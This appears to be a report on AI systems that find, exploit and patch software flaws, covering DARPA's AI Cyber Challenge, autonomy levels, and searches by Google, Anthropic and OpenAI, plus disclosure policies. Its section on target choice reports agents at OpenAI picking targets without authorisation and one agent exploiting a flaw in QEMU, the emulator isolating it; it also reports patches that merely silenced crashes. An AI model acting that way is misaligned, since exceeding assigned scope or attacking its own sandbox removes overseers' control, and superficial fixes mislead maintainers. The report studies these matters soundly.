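| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one system | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one system | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to submit a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA first announced that the final had 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63, so some accounts say the systems found 54 of 70, or 77%. The systems patched 68% of all 63 flaws and 80% of those they found, but DARPA incorrectly describes the 68% as the share of identified flaws that were patched.

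The rise from 37% to 86% overstates the technical progress. The final used different projects and included only the seven best teams, and the OSS-Fuzz format saved them a lot of engineering work.

The 86% is also the combined recall of seven systems, and no single system came close. Trail of Bits says that Buttercup found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19, so its recall was at most 44%. Atlantis submitted 43 distinct proofs, all correct, so it found at most 68% of the planted flaws. Both figures are upper limits because some of the flaws found may have been real rather than planted.

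#### Real flaws

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and each team found at least one. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, and the systems had patched 12 of them. At least 10 of the 15 Java flaws in their list made a program run out of memory or overflow its stack (the memory it uses to track running functions). Such failures can matter on a public server but are usually less serious than flaws that let an attacker take control.

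#### Costs

DARPA's figure of about $152 is the cost per successful task, which Carney defines as one proof, patch, verdict or bundle. Fixing one flaw could therefore count as several successes. At that rate, the roughly $359,000 the teams spent in total would cover about 2,360 successes. But the submission counts and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues published imply only about 430 correct results, excluding duplicates, or about $830 each. DARPA's figure probably includes duplicates, since one system, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

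A more useful figure is each system's total spending per flaw it proved, which was about $2,400 for Atlantis, $1,400 for Buttercup and $900 for RoboDuck. The totals include any spending on patches but cover only the final round. Each finalist had also received $2 million to develop its system over the preceding year.

DARPA compares the $152 with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is misleading because a bounty usually pays for a new flaw in real software, while in the contest a correct verdict on a warning from the organisers counted as a success.

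### Differences between C and Java

In the semifinal, 11 of the 15 successful patches were for C code. DARPA says the systems had similar success rates in both languages in the final, but figures from Zhang and colleagues suggest that C was still easier, at least for finding flaws.

After the contest, Zhang and colleagues ran a fuzzer on the same targets three times, for up to six hours per fuzz target, to see how much a conventional tool could do alone. It found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The Java programs often needed highly structured inputs, such as valid XML files, and came with poorer sample inputs. Many of the Java flaws also made the program hang or run out of memory instead of crashing at a clear point, and fuzzers handle such failures badly.

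The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer had missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. The fuzzer found four Java flaws, so the systems found at most 18 of the 23 in Java (78%). They found 54 flaws in total, so they found at least 36 of the 40 in C (90%).

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the 22 extra finds to language models, because few teams had made other major improvements to their fuzzers. The models could work out a file format from the source code and write a program that produced valid files. They could also find inputs that still triggered a flaw after the software decoded or decompressed them. But 15 of the 22 flaws were in recent code changes, so the systems had little code to examine. The result is therefore weaker evidence that models can find such flaws in a whole codebase.

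Seven Java flaws remained unpatched both in the contest and in later tests with two patching agents. Four were infinite loops. The agents relied heavily on a crash's stack trace to locate its cause, and a program that never finishes gives them little of that information.

The real flaws show the opposite pattern. According to CyberScoop, the systems patched 11 of the 12 real flaws in Java and none of the six in C. These numbers are too small to show that Java flaws are easier to fix, and the two groups contained different kinds of flaw.

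### What decided the ranking

Atlantis scored 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Buttercup's 219.4. RoboDuck scored 210.7. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to how reliably their systems kept running.

Atlantis earned points in all seven phases of the final. Team Atlanta credits its design, which kept the parts of the system separate so that a failure on one fuzz target did not affect the others. Atlantis still failed silently on every challenge from one Java project, Apache POI. Buttercup stopped making progress after the third phase and RoboDuck after the fourth. The likely cause was Wireshark, whose compiled files took up about a terabyte and could fill a system's disks. Lacrosse failed early, when the machine that coordinated its work ran out of memory.

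An engineer might have fixed some of these problems in minutes by freeing disk space and restarting the system. In an ordinary search, somebody probably would have, and a report on the search might not have mentioned it. The contest shows how much such small interventions can matter.

RoboDuck finished third, behind Buttercup, because of the accuracy penalty, which took 16.3 points off its score. Only 32% of its patches were correct, mainly because it submitted many bad ones on a few challenges. Second place paid $1.5 million more than third.

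Zhang and colleagues also tested how well simple methods could have done. The fuzzer alone found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Two patching agents, given correct proofs, fixed 31 and 33 of them. The group estimates that a system applying these methods reliably would have finished in the top three. This is plausible given how many systems broke down, but nobody entered such a system, and the tests did not include the difficulty of running dozens of jobs at once.

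In the same tests, Claude Code, one of the two agents, produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but human experts rejected 20 of them (38%). Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, for example by limiting how many times a faulty loop could run. The best contest systems had a smaller share of incorrect patches, 16% for Atlantis and 21% for Buttercup. The more accurate systems tended to use extra checks, such as testing a patch against several proofs or fuzzing the patched program.

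Spending on models also rose with the final score, but this doesn't show that spending more improves results, because a system that keeps running makes more requests to its models than one that has crashed.

### How much autonomy the contest demonstrates

The contest shows that AI systems can find, prove and patch flaws in real codebases for days without human intervention. The most-used models included GPT-4o, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. These are much weaker than the models available in late 2026, so the results probably understate what a similar system could do now.

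On the A-scale, planted flaws count only as benchmark evidence, and the organisers' preparation of each target points to A3. The systems met the other main condition for A4, since nobody intervened during the run. Much of the preparation is already done for the roughly 1,000 projects that have fuzz targets in OSS-Fuzz, so their owners could give a system much the same starting point without preparing anything new. For other software, a person or an automated system would first have to write fuzz targets and get the program to run. The contest did not score this ability, because it excluded its five challenges without fuzz targets from the scoring.

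The human work before the final was also extensive. *Two-year Recap* (lkmidas, 2025) describes how members of 42-b3yond-6ug largely gave up coursework and other research to build their system. Five teams had collected sample inputs from public sources in advance. The results therefore reflect a great deal of human expertise built into the scaffolds, although this preparation doesn't make the run itself less autonomous.

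The planted flaws may also have been easier to spot than many real ones. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), curl's maintainer calls those in curl "rather straight forward" and suspects that many current tools could find them, though he says the flaws in other projects may have been harder. Even so, every system in the final failed on two of curl's six planted flaws. Proving those two required building an input that would survive several steps of encryption or similar scrambling, and the models' errors accumulated along the way.

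The contest provides little evidence about logic bugs, because a proof of a vulnerability had to make the program fail in a way a machine could detect. The systems also did not have to choose which software to search or persuade a maintainer to accept a report. The organisers and their partners reported the real flaws afterwards.

The systems have proved difficult to run elsewhere. Chin, Kim and colleagues write in *OSS-CRS* that all seven remained "largely unusable" outside their original teams because they depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer exists. Trail of Bits, however, says that anyone can run Buttercup on a laptop. Neither source is neutral, since Trail of Bits built Buttercup and Chin and colleagues offer their own framework for running the systems.

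DARPA offered each finalist team up to $200,000 to use its system on important software outside the contest, and by March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive. These results show that the technology is useful in practice, but they are not a second test of full automation because the teams chose the projects and worked with the maintainers.

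## Unattended searches of real software

The AI Cyber Challenge tested unattended search mainly on flaws that the organisers had planted. Lbath and colleagues describe similar progress on real software, with models carrying out prescribed steps in early 2024, agents planning whole searches later that year, and the first unattended search that met their standard in mid-2025. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have since run unattended searches on some of the world's most closely studied software.

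### When systems reached each level

Lbath and colleagues used about 53,000 sources to map what AI systems have been shown to do. The map has 128 dated steps, of which 85 rest on direct evidence from real software. The other 43 come from benchmarks or inference, and the group reports them separately.

The table shows when direct evidence first put any system at each level for discovery.

| Date | Level | Evidence |
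|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | A2·C1 | Models carried out single steps, such as writing fuzz targets, in a process that people had designed |
| October 2024 | A3·C1 | Agents planned whole searches and found zero-days that received CVE numbers |
| May 2025 | A3·C2 | Maintainers confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs reported by RepoAudit, an agent that reviews code |
| June 2025 | A4·C1 | Companies on HackerOne judged 72% of XBOW's closed reports to be genuine |
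| August 2025 | A4·C2 | 97% of the flaws that Wang and Zhou's system reported in Android apps held up |
| May 2026 | A4·C3 | Anthropic's Mythos Preview found flaws in code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years |
| July 2026 | A5·C1 | Agents chose their own targets |

Validation reached A4 and A5 on the same dates. Patching reached A4·C1 slightly later, in October 2025. By then CodeMender, a Google agent, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. Maintainers had also merged fixes that other agents wrote for the Linux kernel and for Netty, a networking library.

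Patching reached expert level (C2) in September 2026 with OpenAI's Defense Factory, a service that fixes flaws for the company's partners. The evidence is that developers later withdrew only 0.53% of its fixes. This is a lenient test, because developers withdraw only the bad fixes that somebody notices, and a fragile patch could go unnoticed for years.

#### Dates that depend on developers' own reports

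If Lbath and colleagues leave out E1 evidence, which comes only from developers, the date for A4 in discovery and validation moves from June to August 2025, because XBOW's record no longer counts. The date for patching stays the same. Patch checking changes most, with its first A4 result moving from October 2025 to September 2026 and systems open to the public dropping back to A3.

Some of the remaining evidence is not independent. The August 2025 date is graded E2, but it rests on the Android study, in which Wang and Zhou judged their own system's findings.

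#### How quickly public and open-weight systems followed

The next table shows how many months passed between the first A4 result and the first by a system that anyone could sign up for, or by one that used an open-weight model.

| Task | Correctness | Public systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | C1 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| Validation | C1 | 2.3 | 9.9 |
| Discovery and validation | C2 | 8.9 | 13.7 |
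| Patching | C1 | 0.2 | 9.5 (inferred) |
| Validating the patch | C1 | 6.4 | 11.8 (benchmark only) |

The delay of 8.9 months for expert-level public systems is especially uncertain. When Lbath and colleagues recalculated each delay without the earliest source at either end, they found that this one could shrink to 0.2 months, or about a week. Without the Android study, their earliest evidence of an expert-level unattended search is from May 2026, when both Mythos Preview and Aikido's publicly available agent reached that level.

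The group calls the delays upper bounds because people may have been able to use a system that way before the first documented use. But a company may also have had the first system to reach a level for months before announcing it, which would make the true delay longer than the table shows.

### What people did in three large searches

The searches by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all fit the definition of A4 for discovery, because people chose the target and then did not intervene during the run. The searches differ in how people prepared them and handled the results.

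| Search | Before the run | During the run | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | People chose V8 and set the agent to review new code | Nothing; the search runs automatically once a day | Chrome's developers judge the reports and fix the bugs |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview on open-source projects | People chose a project, set up an isolated copy and wrote a short, general request | Nothing, in almost all cases | Staff sort the findings, and outside experts check the most severe before Anthropic reports them |
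| OpenAI's agents on the Linux kernel | People chose the kernel and built the system of agents | Nothing reported; OpenAI calls the system autonomous | People check every exploit and draft patch |

### Big Sleep: from SQLite to a daily review of Chrome

Google announced Big Sleep's first notable discovery in November 2024. The agent, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind, had found a memory error in SQLite, a database built into many phones and browsers. SQLite's developers fixed the error before it reached an official release.

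Google's researchers partly directed that search by giving the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asking it to look for related problems that the developers had missed. Lbath and colleagues therefore cite Big Sleep's 2024 work as evidence for A3. Google later used the agent on other projects, and by October 2026 outside maintainers had fixed 82 of the 87 flaws on its public list.

Since April 2026, Big Sleep has also reviewed all new changes to V8 every day, so nobody has to pick out suspicious changes for it. Groß counted 45 actionable vulnerabilities in the first six months, about one every four days. The people who confirmed them also work on Chrome, so their confirmation is not independent, but they would have had little reason to change working code for a false report.

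This task is narrower than searching all of V8. New code is also a good place to look for vulnerabilities, because people and fuzzers have had little time to examine it.

Big Sleep works over a long period, as A5 requires, but it stays at A4 because people chose its target.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project gave selected companies and open-source developers access to the model so they could secure their software before others had anything similar.

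#### How the search worked

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a simple scaffold:

1. The team puts the program and its source code in a container with no internet access.
2. The model rates every file from 1 to 5 according to how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. In Greeter, the file that reads names from strangers might get a 5, while a file that only lists greetings would get a 1.
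3. Separate agents each focus on a different file, starting with the highest-rated ones. Each agent reads the code, forms a suspicion and runs the program to test it.
4. The agent either reports a flaw, with a proof, or concludes that there is none.
5. Another agent rereads each report and removes those that describe real but trivial problems.

This set-up is relevant to the dispute over AISLE's test of small models, in which a person had already isolated the faulty function. Each agent here also starts from part of the program, but the model chooses which parts to examine first.

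The person who starts the search doesn't need to be an expert. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and found a working exploit the next morning. Carlini and colleagues do not say how often such attempts failed.

#### OpenBSD and FFmpeg

About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. They turned up the 27-year-old flaw, which let an attacker crash a machine over the network, and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. Dividing the total by the number of findings gives a fairer estimate of a few hundred dollars each, not including the cost of paying people to check them.

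Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a library for processing video, cost roughly $10,000. The model found a 16-year-old flaw, although FFmpeg is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. The underlying mistake dated from 2003 and became a vulnerability when developers reorganised the code in 2010. The vulnerability was not critical, and the team thought an attacker would struggle to exploit it. FFmpeg's developers had fixed three of the model's findings by the time of the announcement.

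Both flaws involve memory errors, as do most of the others the team describes. The researchers focused on such errors partly because a sanitizer can confirm them almost perfectly, and they had not yet seen a false positive in FFmpeg. The results therefore provide less evidence about the model's ability to find logic bugs.

#### Checking thousands of findings

Carlini and colleagues reported thousands of further flaws of high or critical severity. At the time, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, so Anthropic could name only a few. For some of the others, it published a cryptographic fingerprint of a document describing the flaw or exploit. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint and therefore existed in April. Until then, readers can't tell from the fingerprint whether the flaw is real.

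Better evidence came in May, when independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they had assessed, or about 1,587 real flaws, according to Lbath and colleagues. That is far more than in most published tests. The group based its A4·C3 rating mainly on this result.

As with XBOW, precision before human review may be lower, because Anthropic's staff sort through the findings first and may have removed some false ones before the firms saw them.

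The model's severity ratings also seem accurate. Outside experts hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating in 89% of cases and a rating within one level in 98%. They may have agreed more readily if they saw the model's rating before choosing their own. The commercial platforms that Doyensec tested were much less accurate and usually rated flaws too high.

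#### Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was a Glasswing partner. According to Epoch AI's summary, Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as an elite security researcher, though the model found no entirely new class of flaw. Lbath and colleagues use Mozilla's account as evidence for A3·C3 rather than A4, which implies that people still prepared each target or helped when an agent got stuck. They also list Mozilla among three vendors that shipped many times more fixes after searching their own code.

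On Firefox, Claude Mythos Preview improved on the older Claude Opus 4.6 most clearly in exploiting flaws. Opus 4.6 could already find them. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs the model had found, and that all of them were real. But when Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try to turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment.

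### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

On 4 November 2026 OpenAI described a system that finds flaws in the Linux kernel, tests whether they are exploitable and drafts patches. The company focused on local privilege escalation, in which someone who already has limited access to a computer gains full control of it, which can make a minor break-in serious.

#### What the agents did

The work passed through several groups of agents, which Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, summarises:

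| Agents | Job |
|---|---|
| Scouts | Pick out the parts of the kernel most worth examining |
| Analysts | Read those parts and flag suspected flaws |
| Triage agents | Try to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated virtual machine |
| Exploit agents | Test whether the flaw gives an attacker full control, and draft a patch |

The scouts narrowed the search to 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the code, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a Russian news report. Agents chose where to look in OpenAI's search, whereas in the Copy Fail discovery Taeyang Lee suggested which subsystem to scan.

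#### What they found

The agents reproduced 1,724 flaws. For 948 of these, they built an exploit that gave full control, and they drafted a patch. OpenNET adds that another type of exploit, which leaks information, worked for 291 flaws. People then checked each exploit and patch, so these totals do not measure the precision of the agents alone.

The 948 exploits worked on typical versions of Linux with the usual protections switched on. Far fewer worked against the stripped-down, hardened version that Google uses in its kernelCTF competition, where 21 gave full control, so a careful administrator can block most of them. But human competitors had demonstrated only 26 such exploits there in all of 2026, a total that a single run by OpenAI nearly matched.

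Reports disagree about which model carried out the search. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) refers to an unreleased OpenAI model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026) and Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) identify it as GPT-6 Cyber, while OpenNET names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber. The reports may differ because OpenAI compared several models on the kernel. Which model it was affects who could repeat the search, because OpenAI at first offered GPT-6 Cyber only to selected security customers.

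#### What it cost

OpenAI puts the cost of using the model at $1.2 million. That is about $1,280 for each flaw that gave full control, or $700 for each flaw the agents reproduced. OpenNET compares the $1,280 with the $20,000 to $70,000 that hacking competitions pay for a similar exploit.

The comparison favors the agents because a competition prize has to cover a researcher's time and failed attempts, whereas the $1.2 million leaves out the cost of building the system and checking its work. If an expert needed a day to check each exploit and its patch, reviewing all 948 would take one person almost four working years. Even with that expense added, the cost per flaw would probably still be well below the prizes.

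#### How many of the flaws were new

Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that about a third of the flaws were already under public discussion. If that means a third of the 948, roughly 630 were new to the public. The known flaws still count as correct findings, but OpenAI's search did not bring them to light.

Overlap on this scale also suggests that different people and systems are finding the same flaws. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. That figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because it covers flaws that their finders kept secret, while OpenAI's agents may have had access to some of the public discussions. Even so, a finder can no longer assume that an unreported kernel flaw will stay secret for long.

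#### How maintainers responded

OpenAI says only that the system generated patches, which protect users only after maintainers accept them and users install the new version. Some coverage gives the impression that OpenAI has already repaired the kernel. Leong writes that the system "found and fixed" nearly 1,000 flaws, and Fadilpašić's headline uses the word "patched".

OpenAI reports that maintainers are working through the flaws quickly, but they already had a lot to do. TechSpot (2026) reports that each kernel release used to fix around 500 flaws with CVE numbers, and that by September the number was approaching 2,000, largely because of AI tools. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, published before OpenAI's results, quotes maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". OpenAI's 948 flaws alone are nearly twice what a release used to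 fix.

The two descriptions are compatible. Maintainers may deal quickly with the most serious flaws while the rest pile up, and a good draft patch saves them some work, though they still have to check it.

### Was Mythos Preview overhyped?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June 2026. Sceptics had accused Anthropic of exaggeration because GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several benchmarks and had been released without disaster. Epoch AI assessed finding flaws and exploiting them separately, and reached a different conclusion about each.

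#### Exploiting flaws

The evidence for exploitation was strong. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval of 1 to 5 months).

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* independently describes the model as a step up, especially in multi-step simulated attacks. According to Epoch AI, the model completed one of AISI's simulated networks in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had ever completed it.

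#### Finding flaws

Epoch AI was less sure about discovery. Publicly recorded flaws of high or critical severity at 21 major organisations rose just as Mythos Preview appeared, to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Glasswing partners were also enthusiastic. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that Mythos Preview and other frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in less than three weeks.

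But spending rose at the same time. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model through Glasswing. If companies had spent as much on searching with an older model, they might have found many of the same flaws.

The best evidence for this explanation came from curl, whose developers had already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw there and raised four false alarms. curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools had.

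Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that its predecessors had been very good too. In its view, the model's main practical advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. It did not consider the model's abilities mere hype.

An experiment by Carlini and colleagues partly addresses the objection about spending. They ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash the model could cause on a scale from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (full control of the program).

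| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 crashes | 595 crashes |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 crash | A handful |
| Tier 5 | None | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many crashes in the same number of runs, so extra attempts cannot explain the difference. But each run may have cost more, and crashes do not correspond one-to-one with separate vulnerabilities. The grades also depend on skill at exploitation, and nobody disputes that the model improved at that.

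#### What later results add

Later events suggest that curl was a poor guide to other software. The Linux kernel is also closely studied, and AI tools had been searching it for months, yet OpenAI's agents reproduced 1,724 flaws there. OpenAI's stronger models did better in that search, which suggests that better models improve discovery if every model had the same budget.

The earlier searches of curl had not found everything either. According to Lbath and colleagues, by October 2026 curl's maintainer was describing a large volume of high-quality reports, mostly about flaws of low or medium severity. Some of these flaws may be in code written since the spring. But if many are older, Mythos Preview missed them, and the fact that it found so few did not mean that curl had almost none left.

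The model led in exploitation, but within months the open-weight GLM-5.3 nearly matched it on browser flaws. TechSpot reports that GLM-5.3 had also helped uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects by September. The word "helped" leaves open how much of that work people did.

### Systems that choose their own targets

The A5·C1 rating is based on the July 2026 incident, in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI chose their own targets without authorisation. The evidence has the highest grade, E3, because both an affected organisation, Hugging Face, and an independent evaluator, METR, confirmed what happened. Lbath and colleagues mention similar later events involving models from other companies, including Anthropic and Meta.

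None of these incidents was a planned search. They show that agents can choose targets and find real flaws in them, but they provide no reliable estimate of how often agents would succeed if assigned that job. The map has no A5 result for systems available to partners or the public, or for open-weight models.

OpenAI's kernel search was still A4 because people had chosen the kernel as the target, even though its scouts decided which code to examine. One agent strayed from that target, however. OpenNET reports that it noticed QEMU, the emulator that isolated the test machines, was causing repeated crashes, and then found and exploited a flaw in it. The boundary between A4 and A5 therefore depends partly on whether an agent keeps to the target it was given.

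An authorised A5 search is possible in principle. An agent could choose freely among open-source projects whose code it is allowed to copy and test, or among companies that have invited such testing.

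## How flaws found by AI are reported and disclosed

A flaw found by AI stays dangerous until a maintainer fixes it and users install the fix. Most finders report flaws through coordinated disclosure, which developed when flaws were hard to find. AI search strains this practice because maintainers receive more reports and someone else is more likely to find the same flaw while it is still secret.

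### From private report to publication

If an agent found Greeter's missing length check, the people running it would normally follow these steps:

1. They privately send Greeter's maintainer a report, ideally with a proof of vulnerability.
2. The maintainer triages the report, deciding whether the flaw is real, new and serious.
3. A deadline limits how long the flaw stays secret. Google's Project Zero allows 90 days, and the Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure programme of the security company Trend Micro, allows 120.
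4. The maintainer writes, tests and releases a fix.
5. The finders or the maintainer publish the flaw, often with a CVE record. The finders may hold back the technical details for a few more weeks so that users can install the fix first.

Security researchers call the period when a flaw is kept secret an embargo. Without a deadline, a maintainer could leave the flaw unfixed for years while users knew nothing about it, but immediate publication would reveal the flaw to attackers before a fix existed. Syed and Khan (2026) point out in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* that the timing of disclosure is a policy decision with no universal deadline.

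An embargo is harder to keep if the faulty code is in a library that ten companies use in their products. All ten then need to prepare a fix, and any of them can reveal the flaw early. A coordinator can help organise the work. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, credits the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University with a widely adopted guide to such cases.

### Whether somebody else will find the flaw

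An embargo protects users only if attackers do not find the flaw in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues say that the practice therefore presumes that discovery is scarce. The older estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of secret zero-days each year supports this premise. If rediscovery happens at a steady rate and *p* is the share of flaws rediscovered in a year, the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw within *t* days is:

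1 − (1 − *p*)^(*t*/365)

| Rediscovered in a year | Within 30 days | Within 90 days | Within 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 16% | 20% |
| 90% | 17% | 43% | 53% |

Only the first row uses a published estimate. At that rate, a 90-day embargo is very safe. At the higher, illustrative rates, the length of the embargo matters a great deal.

Several signs suggest that the true rate is now well above 5.7% for closely studied software. About a third of the flaws from OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel were already under public discussion. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.5 found a flaw in Firefox that Mozilla patched two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking competition. Five of the six registered Firefox entries were then withdrawn, which suggests that several teams had been relying on the same flaw.

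Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports a rising rate of rediscovery but gives no figure. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, expects other researchers with AI tools to find many of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog before Anthropic reports them.

Two AI systems do not always find the same flaws. When Carettoni and Trummer ran Aikido and XBOW on the same two applications, they could match only seven findings between the two systems. The assumption that others are unlikely to find the same flaw seems weakest for programs such as browsers and the Linux kernel, which many people are searching with strong models. It may still hold for a program that hardly anyone scans.

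### The laboratories' disclosure policies

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws the company finds in open-source software and in closed software it has permission to test. It says a human security researcher generally reviews and confirms each finding before Anthropic reports it. The company labels reports that come from AI and includes a proposed patch where it can. Before sending a large batch to one project, it tries to agree with the maintainer on a sustainable pace.

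On 16 November 2026 Anthropic announced much shorter deadlines for reports it sends from 1 January 2027. Reports already open on that date keep the old ones. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, sets out the changes:

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a high or critical flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publishing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
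| Turning to an outside coordinator if the maintainer does not reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Publishing full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publishing a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

A maintainer who is making progress can get a 14-day extension to the deadline, or 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic negotiates a separate timetable for flaws in critical infrastructure and for those that require a change to an internet standard. If it disagrees with a maintainer about a flaw's severity, it generally accepts the maintainer's view.

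Anthropic has not always published on time under the old policy. In November it had still not published serious flaws that it had reported to maintainers more than 90 days earlier. It gave those maintainers another 30 days before publication.

Anthropic asks for more control over disclosure when outsiders find flaws in its own products. A published version of its bug bounty policy asks researchers not to reveal a flaw until Anthropic has given written confirmation.

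#### OpenAI

OpenAI first published its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) in June 2025, when it said in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that coordinated disclosure would become a necessary practice as AI systems improved. Under the policy, a security engineer reviews every report of a flaw that an automated system finds. The report typically names the affected versions and, where possible, includes a way to reproduce the flaw.

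OpenAI's policy sets no fixed disclosure deadline. The company keeps reports private by default and usually publishes them only with the maintainer's consent. The policy allows it to publish without consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw, the maintainer does not respond, or the maintainer has not acted diligently.

The difference matters most when a maintainer doesn't reply. If Greeter's maintainer never answered a report of a serious flaw, under Anthropic's new policy the case would go to a coordinator after about 15 days and the flaw would be published after 30. OpenAI could also publish the flaw, but nobody could predict when. A fixed date puts pressure on the maintainer but leaves less room for a difficult repair than an open one.

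OpenAI promises that engineers in Patch the Planet, its project with Trail of Bits, will consult the maintainer before they start and develop patches in the form the maintainer's project prefers. It also promises to let maintainers decide how to handle disclosure.

#### Google

Google's Project Zero had a 90-day disclosure deadline before people began using AI to search for software flaws. Google keeps public trackers of the flaws that Project Zero and Big Sleep have found.

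### Anthropic's dashboard and its scanning service

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures on the reports it sends. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that its models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 3,225 |
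| Answered by the maintainer | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), this share includes duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. About 4,100 confirmed findings are not among those reported after review. Some may be duplicates, but Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

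In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, including the number of reports sent, after discovering that many of its findings duplicated one another. Its models had evidently found the same flaws repeatedly. Maintainers had also received several reports about the same problem.

The dashboard also has a ledger of cryptographic fingerprints, with 7,349 entries in early November. Anthropic promises never to remove a fingerprint, so it cannot quietly drop a finding that turns out to be wrong. It reveals the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure window closes.

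Human review is the slowest part of this process. Between early October and 2 November, the number of candidates rose from just over 29,000 to almost 38,000, while the number reviewed rose only from about 6,000 to 6,376. On 8 October, Anthropic responded to the slow pace of review by announcing OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings to open-source projects without human review (*An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026).

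Maintainers have to sign up for Anthropic's OSS Scanner themselves. The *OSS Scanner* page says that the service accepts established projects on which many people's security depends, and recommends it for projects that can already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws. Enrolled projects get their reports sooner but have to identify the false ones themselves.

So far, false positives do not seem to be the main problem. At wolfSSL, an encryption library, 97% of the reports were valid, according to Lbath and colleagues, and radare2's maintainer found no false positives among 372 reports. These examples may be favourable, since projects that were unhappy with the service had less reason to write about it. The new 30- and 45-day deadlines do not apply to unreviewed findings, and Zorz notes that Anthropic did not say which deadline does.

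### What maintainers and bounty programmes experienced

Maintainers have often received much worse reports from strangers. Only about 5% of the reports curl received in 2025 were valid. In July 2025, Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, complained about AI "slop", meaning worthless model-generated text. In January 2026 he announced the end of curl's bug bounty.

By October 2026, Stenberg was saying that curl received many good reports. Better models are probably part of the reason. But without a bounty, people also had less to gain from sending in guesses, which may have stopped some of the bad reports. curl had also joined Patch the Planet, whose engineers remove false findings before the maintainers see them.

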